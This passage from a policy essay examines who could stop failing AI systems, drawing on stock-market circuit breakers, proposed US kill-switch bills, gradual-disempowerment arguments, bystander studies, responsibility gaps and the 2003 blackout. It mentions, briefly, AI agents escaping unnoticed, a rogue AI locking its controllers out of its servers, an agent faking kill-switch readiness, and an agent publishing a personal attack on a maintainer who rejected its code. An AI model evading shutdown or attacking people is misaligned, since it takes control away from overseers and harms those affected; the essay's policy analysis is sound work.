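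An automatic rule avoids both problems. US stock exchanges have had such rules, known as circuit breakers, since the crash of October 1987. The current version compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, with its closing level the day before. A 7% fall stops share trading across the country for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., in the last 35 minutes of normal trading. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. No official has to judge whether the panic is bad enough, and every trader knows the thresholds in advance.

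The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Trading stopped about five minutes after the market opened on 9 and 12 March, within seconds on 16 March, and shortly before 1 p.m. on 18 March. The index never fell 13% in a day, although it lost 12% on 16 March. The pauses gave traders time to check their positions and look for buyers, but they didn't reverse the falls on the first three days, when the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the rules had worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm. The group's own members run the system it was reviewing, and nobody knows how those days would have gone without the pauses, but there is little sign that the pauses made things worse.

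For driverless cars, the equivalent is the minimal risk condition, and how a car reaches it depends on the fault. Under the J3016 standard, a Level 4 car with a minor fault might drive itself back to the depot, while one with a serious fault might have to stop in its lane. The car does this without help, even when the only person in it is asleep.

The rule still has to suit the situation. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car began pulling over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Staying where it was would have been safer, and a bystander could have seen that at once.

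Automatic stops can also make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close together that, after the first pause, many investors rushed to sell before the market shut. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening, in its first week of use.

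Whether an AI system has a safe state to fall into depends on its task. The table gives rough judgements for six tasks.

| Task | What stopping does | Possible safe state | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading shares | Nobody can buy or sell | Pause the market | Hours, perhaps a few days |
| Driving a taxi | Strands the passengers | Stop away from traffic | Minutes to hours |
| Reordering a shop's stock | Shelves slowly empty | Repeat last week's order | Weeks |
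| Deciding health claims | Patients go without medicine | Pay urgent claims and check them later | Days to weeks |
| Sorting hospital referrals | Urgent patients wait with everyone else | None that is simple | Hours to days |
| Balancing a power grid | Causes blackouts | None without trained operators | Seconds to minutes |

A task can have a safe state other than stopping if mistakes in one direction do little harm and are easy to correct. For example, the insurer could pay every health claim while its agents were off. Suppose it normally refuses 10% of claims and the average claim is worth £100. Over three days, it would pay 3,000 claims that it would normally refuse, at a cost of £300,000. That is small next to the £9 million a year that it saves by using the agents, and it could recover some of the money later. It would also need a limit on large claims, or fraudsters would soon exploit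 the policy.

Software could mark every hospital referral urgent, but that wouldn't create any more appointments. It would shift the delay to the patients least able to wait. Aircraft in flight, water treatment and intensive care pose a similar problem because no one can leave them unattended for long.

So the case for automatic stops is good for trading and taxis, but for claims it probably depends on somebody having designed the default beforehand. A stop also needs a trigger. Trading halts can use the S&P 500, a single number that everybody can see, but the heart-drug fault doesn't show up in the total number of decisions or the speed of the agents. The insurer could program its system to alert staff and restore the old model whenever refusals for any group of drugs doubled in a day. That would catch this fault, but somebody would have to think of tracking drug groups first, and the next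 fault might affect one region or age group instead.

People are also needed after automated systems stop. During San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited in the road. Restarting can be more dangerous than stopping. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants as the model for emergency shutdowns. But the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery happened while workers were restarting a unit.

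The stock market also had a fallback operator behind its circuit breakers. Shares began to recover only after 23 March 2020, when the Federal Reserve promised to buy as much government debt as necessary and Congress was close to agreeing a rescue package. The two effects are hard to separate, but a 15-minute trading pause is much more useful when some institution can act during it.

### The power to shut down AI

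Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, consider that lawmakers' proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified.

Even within the US government, it is unsettled who should decide. On 23 July 2026, members of Congress introduced both the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give an emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act, which would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. If both passed, the two secretaries could give different orders about the same model, with no rule for which order took precedence. Before 2003, airline pilots had the same problem when controllers and collision alerts gave them conflicting instructions.

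What the switch shuts off also varies. A suspension under the FRONTIER Act could cover a model's training and internal use as well as its release to customers. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that a shutdown can happen at several levels, from the chips and the data centre to the software and the network, and that each level may have a different owner. The action at any level can be narrow or broad, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre, or blocking one internet address or many. For the heart-drug fault, a narrow action would return one vendor's agents to the earlier model, while a broad one would take the model away from every business that uses it, including hospitals where it was working well.

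Before giving an order, an official would therefore have to find out where the incident was coming from, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check that it had worked. The hardest case is an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing, because stopping it may take several broad shutdowns by different owners.

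An official may also lack proof of which developer is responsible. In the July break-in, OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until a week after the intrusion had ended. Before then, an official would have had to either wait for proof or guess which developer to shut down, and a wrong guess could have stopped the work of thousands of companies for no benefit.

Critics also worry about why an official might use the power. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the obvious example. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted while the order was in force that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had already fallen out with the company, publicly praised the decision. This doesn't prove bad faith, since the government said the models' safeguards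 were too weak. But a company that had quarrelled with an administration would have good reason to fear a broad power to switch off its product.

Supporters of a designated operator can cite the same episode in their favor, and I find their reply persuasive. Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, writes that Washington "had to improvise" with a trade law that contained no risk thresholds and no graduated options. Without a designated operator, the government still shut down two models, with fewer rules than the bill would impose. Lawfare similarly concludes that Congress must create a proper framework if the government is going to switch models on and off. The choice may therefore be whether to put conditions on a power the government has already used. A good law would limit the official to the narrowest action that works, require a written reason, and make the order expire after a few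 days unless a judge extended it.

#### A target for attackers

A kill switch could also be dangerous if someone other than its operator gained control of it. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that a mandatory switch is a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in on purpose and attackers will look for. As AI agents move into banks, power grids and water systems, the Act would put the same weakness into all of them. He expects defenders to lose more often than not. He also asks why a foreign government would rely on American AI agents that their developer must be able to switch off remotely.

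The Clipper Chip was a 1993 US government design for encrypting phone calls and data while still letting the authorities listen in. O'Grady concedes that the risks differ, since the chip threatened people's privacy and a kill switch would threaten a system's availability.

A second difference makes the chip a weaker precedent than it looks. The flaw that the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994 let users forge the part of the message that gave the government access, so they could keep the strong encryption and lock the government out. It didn't let strangers listen to anyone's calls. The equivalent for a kill switch would be a developer, or perhaps an AI agent, making the switch look ready when it wasn't.

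A better precedent for O'Grady's fear is the attack on the satellite company Viasat on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Attackers got into the part of the network that managed customers' modems and used the company's ordinary management commands to deliver and run a program they had written to wipe the modems' memory. This disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe and cut off remote monitoring of around 5,800 wind turbines.

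How much this matters depends on the design. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government sends an order to the developer, whose own staff carry it out, mostly with controls they need anyway. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can already stop it, and Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off is technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable". In that case, the bill adds little to the danger. An attacker could forge an order, but the developer could call the official back on a known number before obeying.

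Nitzberg's suggestion is much riskier. He would make each data-centre chip stop unless it received a "keep-alive" signal from the authorities every minute. This applies the automatic safe state to AI as a whole, and it would stop a rogue system even if no official acted. But if an attacker or a software error interrupted the signal, it would also stop the chips that hospitals, banks and insurers use. For most purposes, a switch that needs two people at the data centre is better. It would be slower but much harder to use from another country.

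The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a July 2026 opinion piece, starts with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out. The authors would rather have rigorous testing, secure design and resilience, and O'Grady similarly prefers mandatory testing by simulated attack, stronger security requirements and clear liability. These measures would reduce the number of emergencies, and governments should probably adopt them whatever they decide about switches. But if an AI has already locked its controllers out, somebody still has to get to the power supply.

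### An office that could not act

Designating a fallback operator might also achieve very little. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI system rebelling. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff public offices, and serve as police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI does this work instead, the government loses one of its main reasons to listen to people, even if elections continue. The paper compares this with states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their taxpayers.

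The paper is not about fallback operators, but its argument bears on each of the things that an operator would need.

If AI companies came to pay a large part of a country's taxes, stopping a major model would also cut the government's revenue, so other ministers would have a strong reason to talk the responsible official out of it.

A more immediate problem is that the operator might not learn of a failure. Suppose the insurance regulator sorts its complaints with software that runs on the same model as the insurers' agents. The fault that makes the agents refuse valid claims for heart drugs could also make the regulator's software mark the resulting complaints as groundless, and the regulator would then notice nothing unusual.

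Enforcement depends on people too. If AI agents carry out the inspections, an order that stops their model also stops the inspections. The official would then have to choose between leaving a faulty model running and having no way to check whether anyone had obeyed.

The staff might disappear before any of this happened. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will replace, while people still do the job. A student who expects agents to decide all claims by 2030 is unlikely to train as an assessor in 2027, so a law that told the insurer to keep 75 assessors might leave it with vacancies. Companies that insist on close human oversight also lose business to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues write that oversight boards may remain in place but would struggle to control the systems that carry out policy.

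Something like the empty title already exists for electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped tomorrow and had to be stopped by cutting its power, neither federal nor state officials in the US could do so quickly and lawfully. They might not know where the system was running. Data centres also have backup power, which kept some of them going in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. It is unclear who could order what, and if the companies didn't cooperate, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

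That is a strong warning against creating an office and doing nothing more, but a weaker argument against the office itself, because a government could work on the problems they list. Officials could keep a register of large data centres, agree shutdown procedures with the operators, and ask Congress to settle who may give the order. This work is unlikely to get done until someone has the job of doing it.

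The long-run argument has drawn more basic disagreement. When the paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he doubted this kind of failure could happen if developers learned, at little extra cost, to make each AI system do what its designers intend. He argued that people with loyal and very capable AI advisers could ask whether they were losing control and what to do about it.

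Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this reply and say that aligning individual systems is not enough. The five insurers show why they might be right. A perfectly loyal adviser would tell each insurer to choose the most popular model and keep few assessors, because that is most profitable for that insurer, and the shared weakness would remain. Greenblatt's side could answer that the government would also have loyal advisers, who would tell it to require a reserve. The disagreement is then about whether governments would still want that advice and be able to act on it. I think they would for some time, mainly because they depend heavily on people who work. In 2025, more than four-fifths of US federal revenue came from individual income and payroll taxes.

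The comparison with oil states is also less settled than the paper suggests. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that oil did hold back democracy from about 1980, after many governments had taken over foreign oil companies and begun to receive much more of the revenue. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. If AI revenue works the same way, a country that sets up checks on power while it still depends on its taxpayers has a better chance of keeping those checks.

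This argument gives governments a reason to designate an operator early and to protect it from the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. US bank regulators offer a partial model. Several of them are funded by fees from the banks they supervise, which might make them reluctant to close one. But since 1991, the law has normally required them to put a bank into receivership within 90 days once its capital falls to 2% of its assets. An AI operator could have a similar duty with a fixed trigger, along with its own trained staff and monitoring software from a developer whose models the insurers don't use. All of this would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong, and a government that had come to rely on AI companies for its income would find it easy to cut.

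## Does shared responsibility mean that nobody acts?

Paying for a separate operator makes sense only if nobody else would do the job anyway. When the heart-drug fault appears, five insurers, a vendor, a developer and a regulator could each respond, and the patients need only one of them to start. But each might wait for the others. Psychologists have studied this in individuals since the 1960s. They call it diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less duty to act when many people could.

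### What bystanders do

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each of 72 students alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and begging for help until his microphone cut out about two minutes after he began to speak. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not find out what anyone else was doing.

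In an experiment by Darley and Latané, 85% of the students who thought they alone could hear a man having a seizure left the room to report it before his voice cut out. The share fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who believed four others were. The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students respectively. Many of those who stayed had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide whether to act. The students also said that the other listeners had made no difference to them, which is a reason to be wary of people's own accounts of why they waited.

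The victim mainly cares whether anybody comes. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting and decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ = 0.84,

which is almost the same as the 85% chance with a single listener. What the victim lost was time. Forty-five seconds into the seizure, his chance of having got help was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

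Evidence from street fights is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or help a victim. On average, nearly four of about 16 bystanders intervened, so help came even though most people did nothing. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds of help by 1.1. If the odds were 10 to 1, one more person would make them 11 to 1, raising the chance of help from 90.9% to 91.7%.

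Philpot and colleagues defined help broadly, counting a calming gesture, and their footage came from busy city centres. They did not test whether each person was less likely to help in company than alone. Their results are compatible with the seizure experiment, because a crowd can make each member more hesitant and still contain someone who acts.

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. Other people's presence lowered helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average, a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when the attacker was present and when the bystanders knew one another. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and more clearly, and that other bystanders can offer physical support.

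In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, against 6% of those sitting with another person. When he was large and looked dangerous, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with another person went to help.

Unlike these studies, a 1975 study by the psychologist Thomas Moriarty tested what happens when somebody has the job of acting. A researcher on a New York beach left a radio on a blanket and walked away, and a second researcher then stole it. When the first researcher had only made small talk with the person on the next blanket, 4 of 20 people tried to stop the thief. When the first researcher had asked that person to watch the things, 19 of 20 did. This is probably the best experimental evidence for designating a fallback operator. The request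 took a few seconds, and the neighbour agreed to it before anything went wrong. But the job was easy, because anyone can recognise a theft and shout.

### From bystanders to institutions

Unlike bystanders, institutions can talk to each other beforehand, and they have contracts and legal duties. But their lawyers may advise them to admit nothing.

The heart-drug fault resembles the seizure more than the street fight. Each insurer sees only its own refusals, and none knows whether another has already called the vendor. The signs are also much fainter than those of a man choking. Bystanders stepped in to help during the fights partly because everyone could see what was happening and who else was helping.

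In the street, almost any help was useful and several people could each do a little, but only the developer can restore the earlier model for everyone, however many insurers are involved. Darley and Latané distinguish dealing with an emergency directly, which may take skill or strength, from reporting it to someone qualified, which anybody can do. Having many companies helps with reporting. If each of the five insurers independently had a 30% chance of spotting and reporting the fault within a week, the chance that at least one did so would be about 83%. The students in the experiment could report to a research assistant at the end of the corridor. The insurers need an equivalent, such as a contact at the developer who knows what to do with a complaint about heart drugs.

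Diffusion of responsibility also doesn't explain every failure. Before the Überlingen collision, the Karlsruhe controller tried to call Zurich three times but had no working telephone line. Hugging Face dealt with the July break-in by itself, and OpenAI was slow because it didn't know that its agents were responsible. Nobody in these cases seems to have held back because someone else might act.

A better example of institutions leaving a job to each other is OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. Some of the richest companies relied on it, but before 2014 it received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a two-year-old flaw in the program that let strangers read passwords and other data from the memory of affected servers. The big websites repaired their copies within days. About a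 dozen technology companies then pledged several million dollars to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

Companies neglected the upkeep partly because each saved money by leaving it to others. Even so, the contrast between the two years before the announcement and the few days after it is probably a fair guide to how companies will behave with AI. They will usually react to a visible emergency, but they are much less likely to watch for a hidden fault in something they all share, or to pay for trained staff in case it fails.

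### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Philosophers have instead asked who is to blame afterwards. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

Thompson preferred to ask of each person whether their action or failure to act helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted freely and knew what they were doing. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group. For the heart-drug fault, his approach would mean looking at the engineer who released the update, the vendor's tester who didn't check it and the insurer's head of operations who never looked at refusal rates. Each might deserve some blame, but the engineer has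 the best excuse because she had no reason to think about heart drugs.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) quotes his description of a "responsibility gap", in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Matthias thought a society must either use learning machines and accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for what they do, or insist on human responsibility and do without the machines.

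Philosophers still disagree about whether learning machines create a new problem of responsibility. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap is either the problem of many hands or the older question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

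*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) is the most useful contribution for a fallback operator. It argues that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that bureaucracies and companies can create such gaps without any learning machine. The table applies the four gaps to the insurance example.

| Gap | What is missing | In the heart-drug fault |
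|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | No one at the developer could have foreseen the effect on heart drugs |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision | An assessor can't tell a patient why the agents refused the claim |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to citizens | A public sickness fund can't explain its refusals because a private vendor runs the agents |
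| Active responsibility | Someone who sees a duty to prevent the harm and can fulfil it | Nobody watches refusal rates for each group of drugs |

Active responsibility is the only one of these that could get the patients their medicine. The others concern what people say to each other about a decision, or whom they blame for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the active gap as the risk that people who design, use or control AI are not "sufficiently aware, capable, and motivated" to meet their obligations. This is close to three of the four conditions for a fallback operator: situational awareness, ability and duty. It leaves out the fourth, authority, which matters just as much. An assessor might notice the pattern, know that the refusals are wrong and badly want to fix them, but have no right to overrule the agents.

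Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful. Still, filling the culpability gap doesn't automatically fill the active responsibility gap. A law that made the developer pay for every wrong refusal would give it a strong reason to test updates, but the insurer would still have no one to decide urgent claims by hand.

### A procedure with one decider

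*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that it is hard to design a procedure in which several parties share the decisions but only one of them is ever responsible for the result.

Formally, a person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, they had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. A procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if at least one of its possible endings has two or more responsible people. The results cover procedures in which people act one after another and everyone knows the earlier moves.

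Suppose the insurer goes first. It can switch off its agents, which ends the wrongful refusals, or wait. If it waits, the developer can restore the old model, which also ends them, or do nothing. If neither acts, the refusals continue. Each could have prevented this, so both are responsible and the procedure allows diffusion of responsibility.

Naumov and Tao call someone a "dictator" at a given point if that person can then secure any possible outcome, whatever the others do. They prove that a procedure without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, somebody has this power at some point. If such a procedure has only two parties, one of them must have it from the start.

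This condition is necessary but not sufficient, as the US Constitution shows. If the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden him. Yet from the start, Congress could have ensured either that the bill became law or that it failed.

In the insurance example, a third party such as a regulator can remove the diffusion of responsibility by first choosing whether the insurer or the developer will handle the fault. The chosen company alone then decides whether the refusals end. If the regulator picks the insurer and the insurer does nothing, only the insurer is responsible, because the developer had no decision to make and the regulator could not have guaranteed a good result by picking either company. Incident command for wildfires similarly first settles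 who is in charge, then leaves the decisions to that person.

However, the chosen company must be able to bring about every outcome. Suppose the best outcome requires the developer to restore the old model while the insurer's assessors work through the urgent claims. Neither company can do both, so neither can be the single decider unless the other has to obey it. Giving each company the part it can do makes sense for other reasons, but two companies will then be responsible for some outcomes.

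That may be acceptable, because diffusion in this formal sense is different from people failing to act. An airline captain and a dispatcher can each stop a flight from departing. If it leaves in bad weather, either could have prevented it, so the procedure allows diffusion. Airlines accept this because two people are more likely to catch a mistake, and both know it is their job to look. The theorem is mainly about who answers for the result. It has little bearing on whether anyone will notice a hidden fault, since it assumes that everyone can see what has happened so far.

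### The moral crumple zone

Naming one person can create the opposite problem, a moral crumple zone. Madeleine Clare Elish named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision killed the air traffic controller who had been on duty. The controller's managers had made or tolerated the arrangements he was working under on the night of the collision. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including managers, of negligent homicide.

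In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore real responsibility, because she should have been watching and could have braked. But Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one, leaving one person to watch the road for hours while the car did nearly all the driving.

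The same could happen to emergency workers who supervise groups of drones. Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review for a Dutch research project, that operators may remain formally responsible after losing any practical chance to interrupt the system or disagree with it. Unless an organisation specifies who is responsible for what, he expects the blame to fall on whoever is closest to the drones. Longo selected the literature by relevance and did not measure how often this happens.

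Governments often rely on a human overseer without checking whether the overseer can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. He found that they rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the available evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

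Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency adopted the system. For the insurer, this would be like having to pass the drill before switching on the agents. Collecting this evidence takes time and money, and an agency might leave a useful system unused in the meantime. That seems acceptable for decisions about benefits or medicine, but harder to justify for sorting a council's post.

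In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) call it "nominal responsibility" when a person is responsible on paper but has no authority to step in. They argue that this is one of 20 conditions under which nobody can be held to account for what an AI system does. They drew the conditions from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals.

Nguyen and colleagues found 48 passages about responsibility spread within an organisation, 48 about responsibility spread between organisations, and only six about nominal responsibility. These counts show how much material supports each condition, not how common it is. Another 20 passages, all from the interviews, describe professionals who had no contact with the standards that applied to their work. A law that required a named person would have the same weakness if that person didn't know about the law.

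They then checked OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run AI agents on their own computers, against their list and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular software library rejected code that an OpenClaw agent submitted, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent.

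The study is better at listing problems than at proving that they are unavoidable. The researchers chose OpenClaw, an extreme case, partly for its autonomy. One of them coded all the interviews, although the whole team reviewed the codes. They count nominal responsibility as present because OpenClaw has no central kill switch. But the person running the agent could have prevented the attack, as they acknowledge, so the incident was mainly a failure to identify that person. They also accept that an organisation can often fix diffusion of responsibility internally by allocating it clearly. Only a few of their conditions cannot be remedied, such as an AI system's inability to feel punishment.

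Some people have proposed making the AI itself answerable when no owner can be found. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares such agents to ships. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could likewise seize the money an ownerless agent uses to pay for its servers. This might compensate a victim, but it would not provide anyone to take over the agent's work.

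### When naming someone helps

Naming someone to do a job helps most when several parties could do it but none has to, as was the case on the beach and, for years, with OpenSSL. Watching refusal rates for each group of drugs is such a job. It takes a few minutes a week and any of the companies could arrange it, but it will probably not happen until someone is named to do it.

Naming a responsible person does little if that person lacks the means to act. Suppose the insurer makes a claims supervisor "responsible for the agents' decisions". She has a stop button, but the agents decide 10,000 claims during her eight-hour shift, which gives her less than three seconds for each. Some researchers call it a responsibility vacuum when people approve more than they could possibly understand. She can't restore the old model, and if she presses the button she will have 25 assessors and a queue that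 grows by 9,000 claims a day. When a patient dies, the insurer will be able to name the person responsible but will have learned very little about how to prevent another death.

The insurer could instead name its head of operations as the person responsible. He decides how many assessors to keep, sees the refusal rates every morning and can send urgent claims to people without asking anyone. He also negotiates the vendor's contract and can insist on a right to go back to the old model. The Senior Managers Regime tries to do roughly this by giving responsibility to people with power over budgets and suppliers. He might still miss the fault, but it would be fair to ask him to explain why he missed it.

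Blaming the supervisor would also give the company the wrong incentive. If the penalty for a failure falls on someone who could not have prevented it, the people who could have prevented it have no more reason than before to prevent the next one.

A named operator might make everyone else relax. The seizure experiment offers a little evidence against this. In one version, all five students reported the seizure even though they had heard that the other listener was preparing for medical school and sometimes worked in an emergency ward. Five students are far too few to settle the question, and all were strangers to the supposed medic. A safer arrangement is to name a deputy too and specify when the deputy takes over, as airlines do with dispatchers who can't reach the captain.

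If all five insurers shared a fault, having a well-chosen head of operations at each would still not be enough. Someone outside the companies would have to make the decisions that affect them all, or choose who makes them, as the regulator did in the formal example.

One practical test is whether the named person can refuse the job. A captain who finds an aircraft unfit to fly can decline to take off, and the airline has to repair it or find another. A head of operations who can only sign the form is probably there to take the blame. He would have some real control over the risk he was accepting if he could keep the agents from starting work until he had enough assessors, a useful alert and a way back to the old model.

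## Could any operator know enough and act in time?

An alert helps a head of operations only while it works. On 14 August 2003, the alarms in an Ohio control room stopped working without anyone noticing, and about two hours later some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The operators in that room had the job, the authority and a written plan for cutting off customers in an emergency, but for most of the afternoon they didn't know there was an emergency.

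### Ohio, 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the power lines around Cleveland and Akron, relied on a computer system to alert its operators when a line failed or a voltage left its safe range. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the last valid alarm came at 14:14. The alarm program had probably stalled while processing an event, and the system had no way to warn operators that the alarms had stopped working. The system still collected correct data, so an operator who knew about the fault could have searched the screens by hand, though slowly.

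At 14:41 the main server failed, and its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later. The system automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff after both failures. They restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. The investigators found no sign that the staff told the operators about the failures, and the staff did not ask them whether the alarms were working.

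Meanwhile, three of the main lines feeding the Cleveland area failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, after each touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, a limit for short periods, and the first was at only 44% of that limit. But each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines, and the third had been running at an estimated 120% of its normal rating for about ten minutes before it failed.

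Warnings came by telephone. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called about a shared line that had briefly cut out. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and did not follow it up. The neighbour called again at 15:19 and got the same answer, and its staff then decided to treat their own reading as a "fluke". A nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes, which one FirstEnergy operator thought might be "somebody else's problem". The operators kept separate handwritten logs, one operator worked across the hall from the others, and they rarely passed on what callers had told them. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, one of them told the computer staff that they had "something seriously sick".

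FirstEnergy also had a reliability coordinator above it, an organisation called MISO, which could order utilities to cut off customers. One of MISO's main tools was a program that estimates the state of the grid so that staff can test what would happen if another line failed. It was effectively out of use from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst switched off its automatic runs to fix an error, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. When staff restarted it at about 14:40, it still could not produce an answer, because its data showed a line in another coordinator's area as working when it was down. MISO received signals that switches had opened on FirstEnergy's lines, but its operators had to look up which line each switch belonged to, and they missed the signals. They learned of the 15:05 failure from a log that evening.

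The investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost, could have stopped the blackout from spreading. Their modelling suggested that the cut would have worked at any time before 16:06, when the critical line failed, but they also thought it might have been too late by 15:46. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, so even a prompt decision would have taken time to carry out.

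After 16:06 the failure spread too fast for anyone to stop. Lines and power stations shut down automatically to avoid damage, and by 16:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into separate pieces. Some places in the United States had no power for four days. A person who understood the situation would have had perhaps 40 minutes to an hour to act before 16:06, but FirstEnergy's operators spent most of that time believing that the system was fine.

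The people who already held the role failed because they did not know enough about what was happening. MISO, the coordinator, also had less authority than it should have had, because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO power over it. The investigators thought MISO should have issued orders anyway. But clearer legal power would have made little difference, because MISO could not see which lines were down.

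The investigators counted seven violations of NERC's grid rules, but compliance was voluntary at the time. In 2005 Congress acted on the investigators' recommendation to make the rules binding, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*. They became mandatory in 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day (ElectricNet, 2007).

Binding rules did not solve the problem. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2016) lists poor situational awareness among the causes of another blackout, in the American Southwest and part of Mexico, in 2011. The petition, filed nearly 13 years after the alarm failed in FirstEnergy's control room, asked the federal regulator to approve a rule aimed at that fault. The resulting standard, NERC's *TOP-010-1*, requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm processor fails.

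### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

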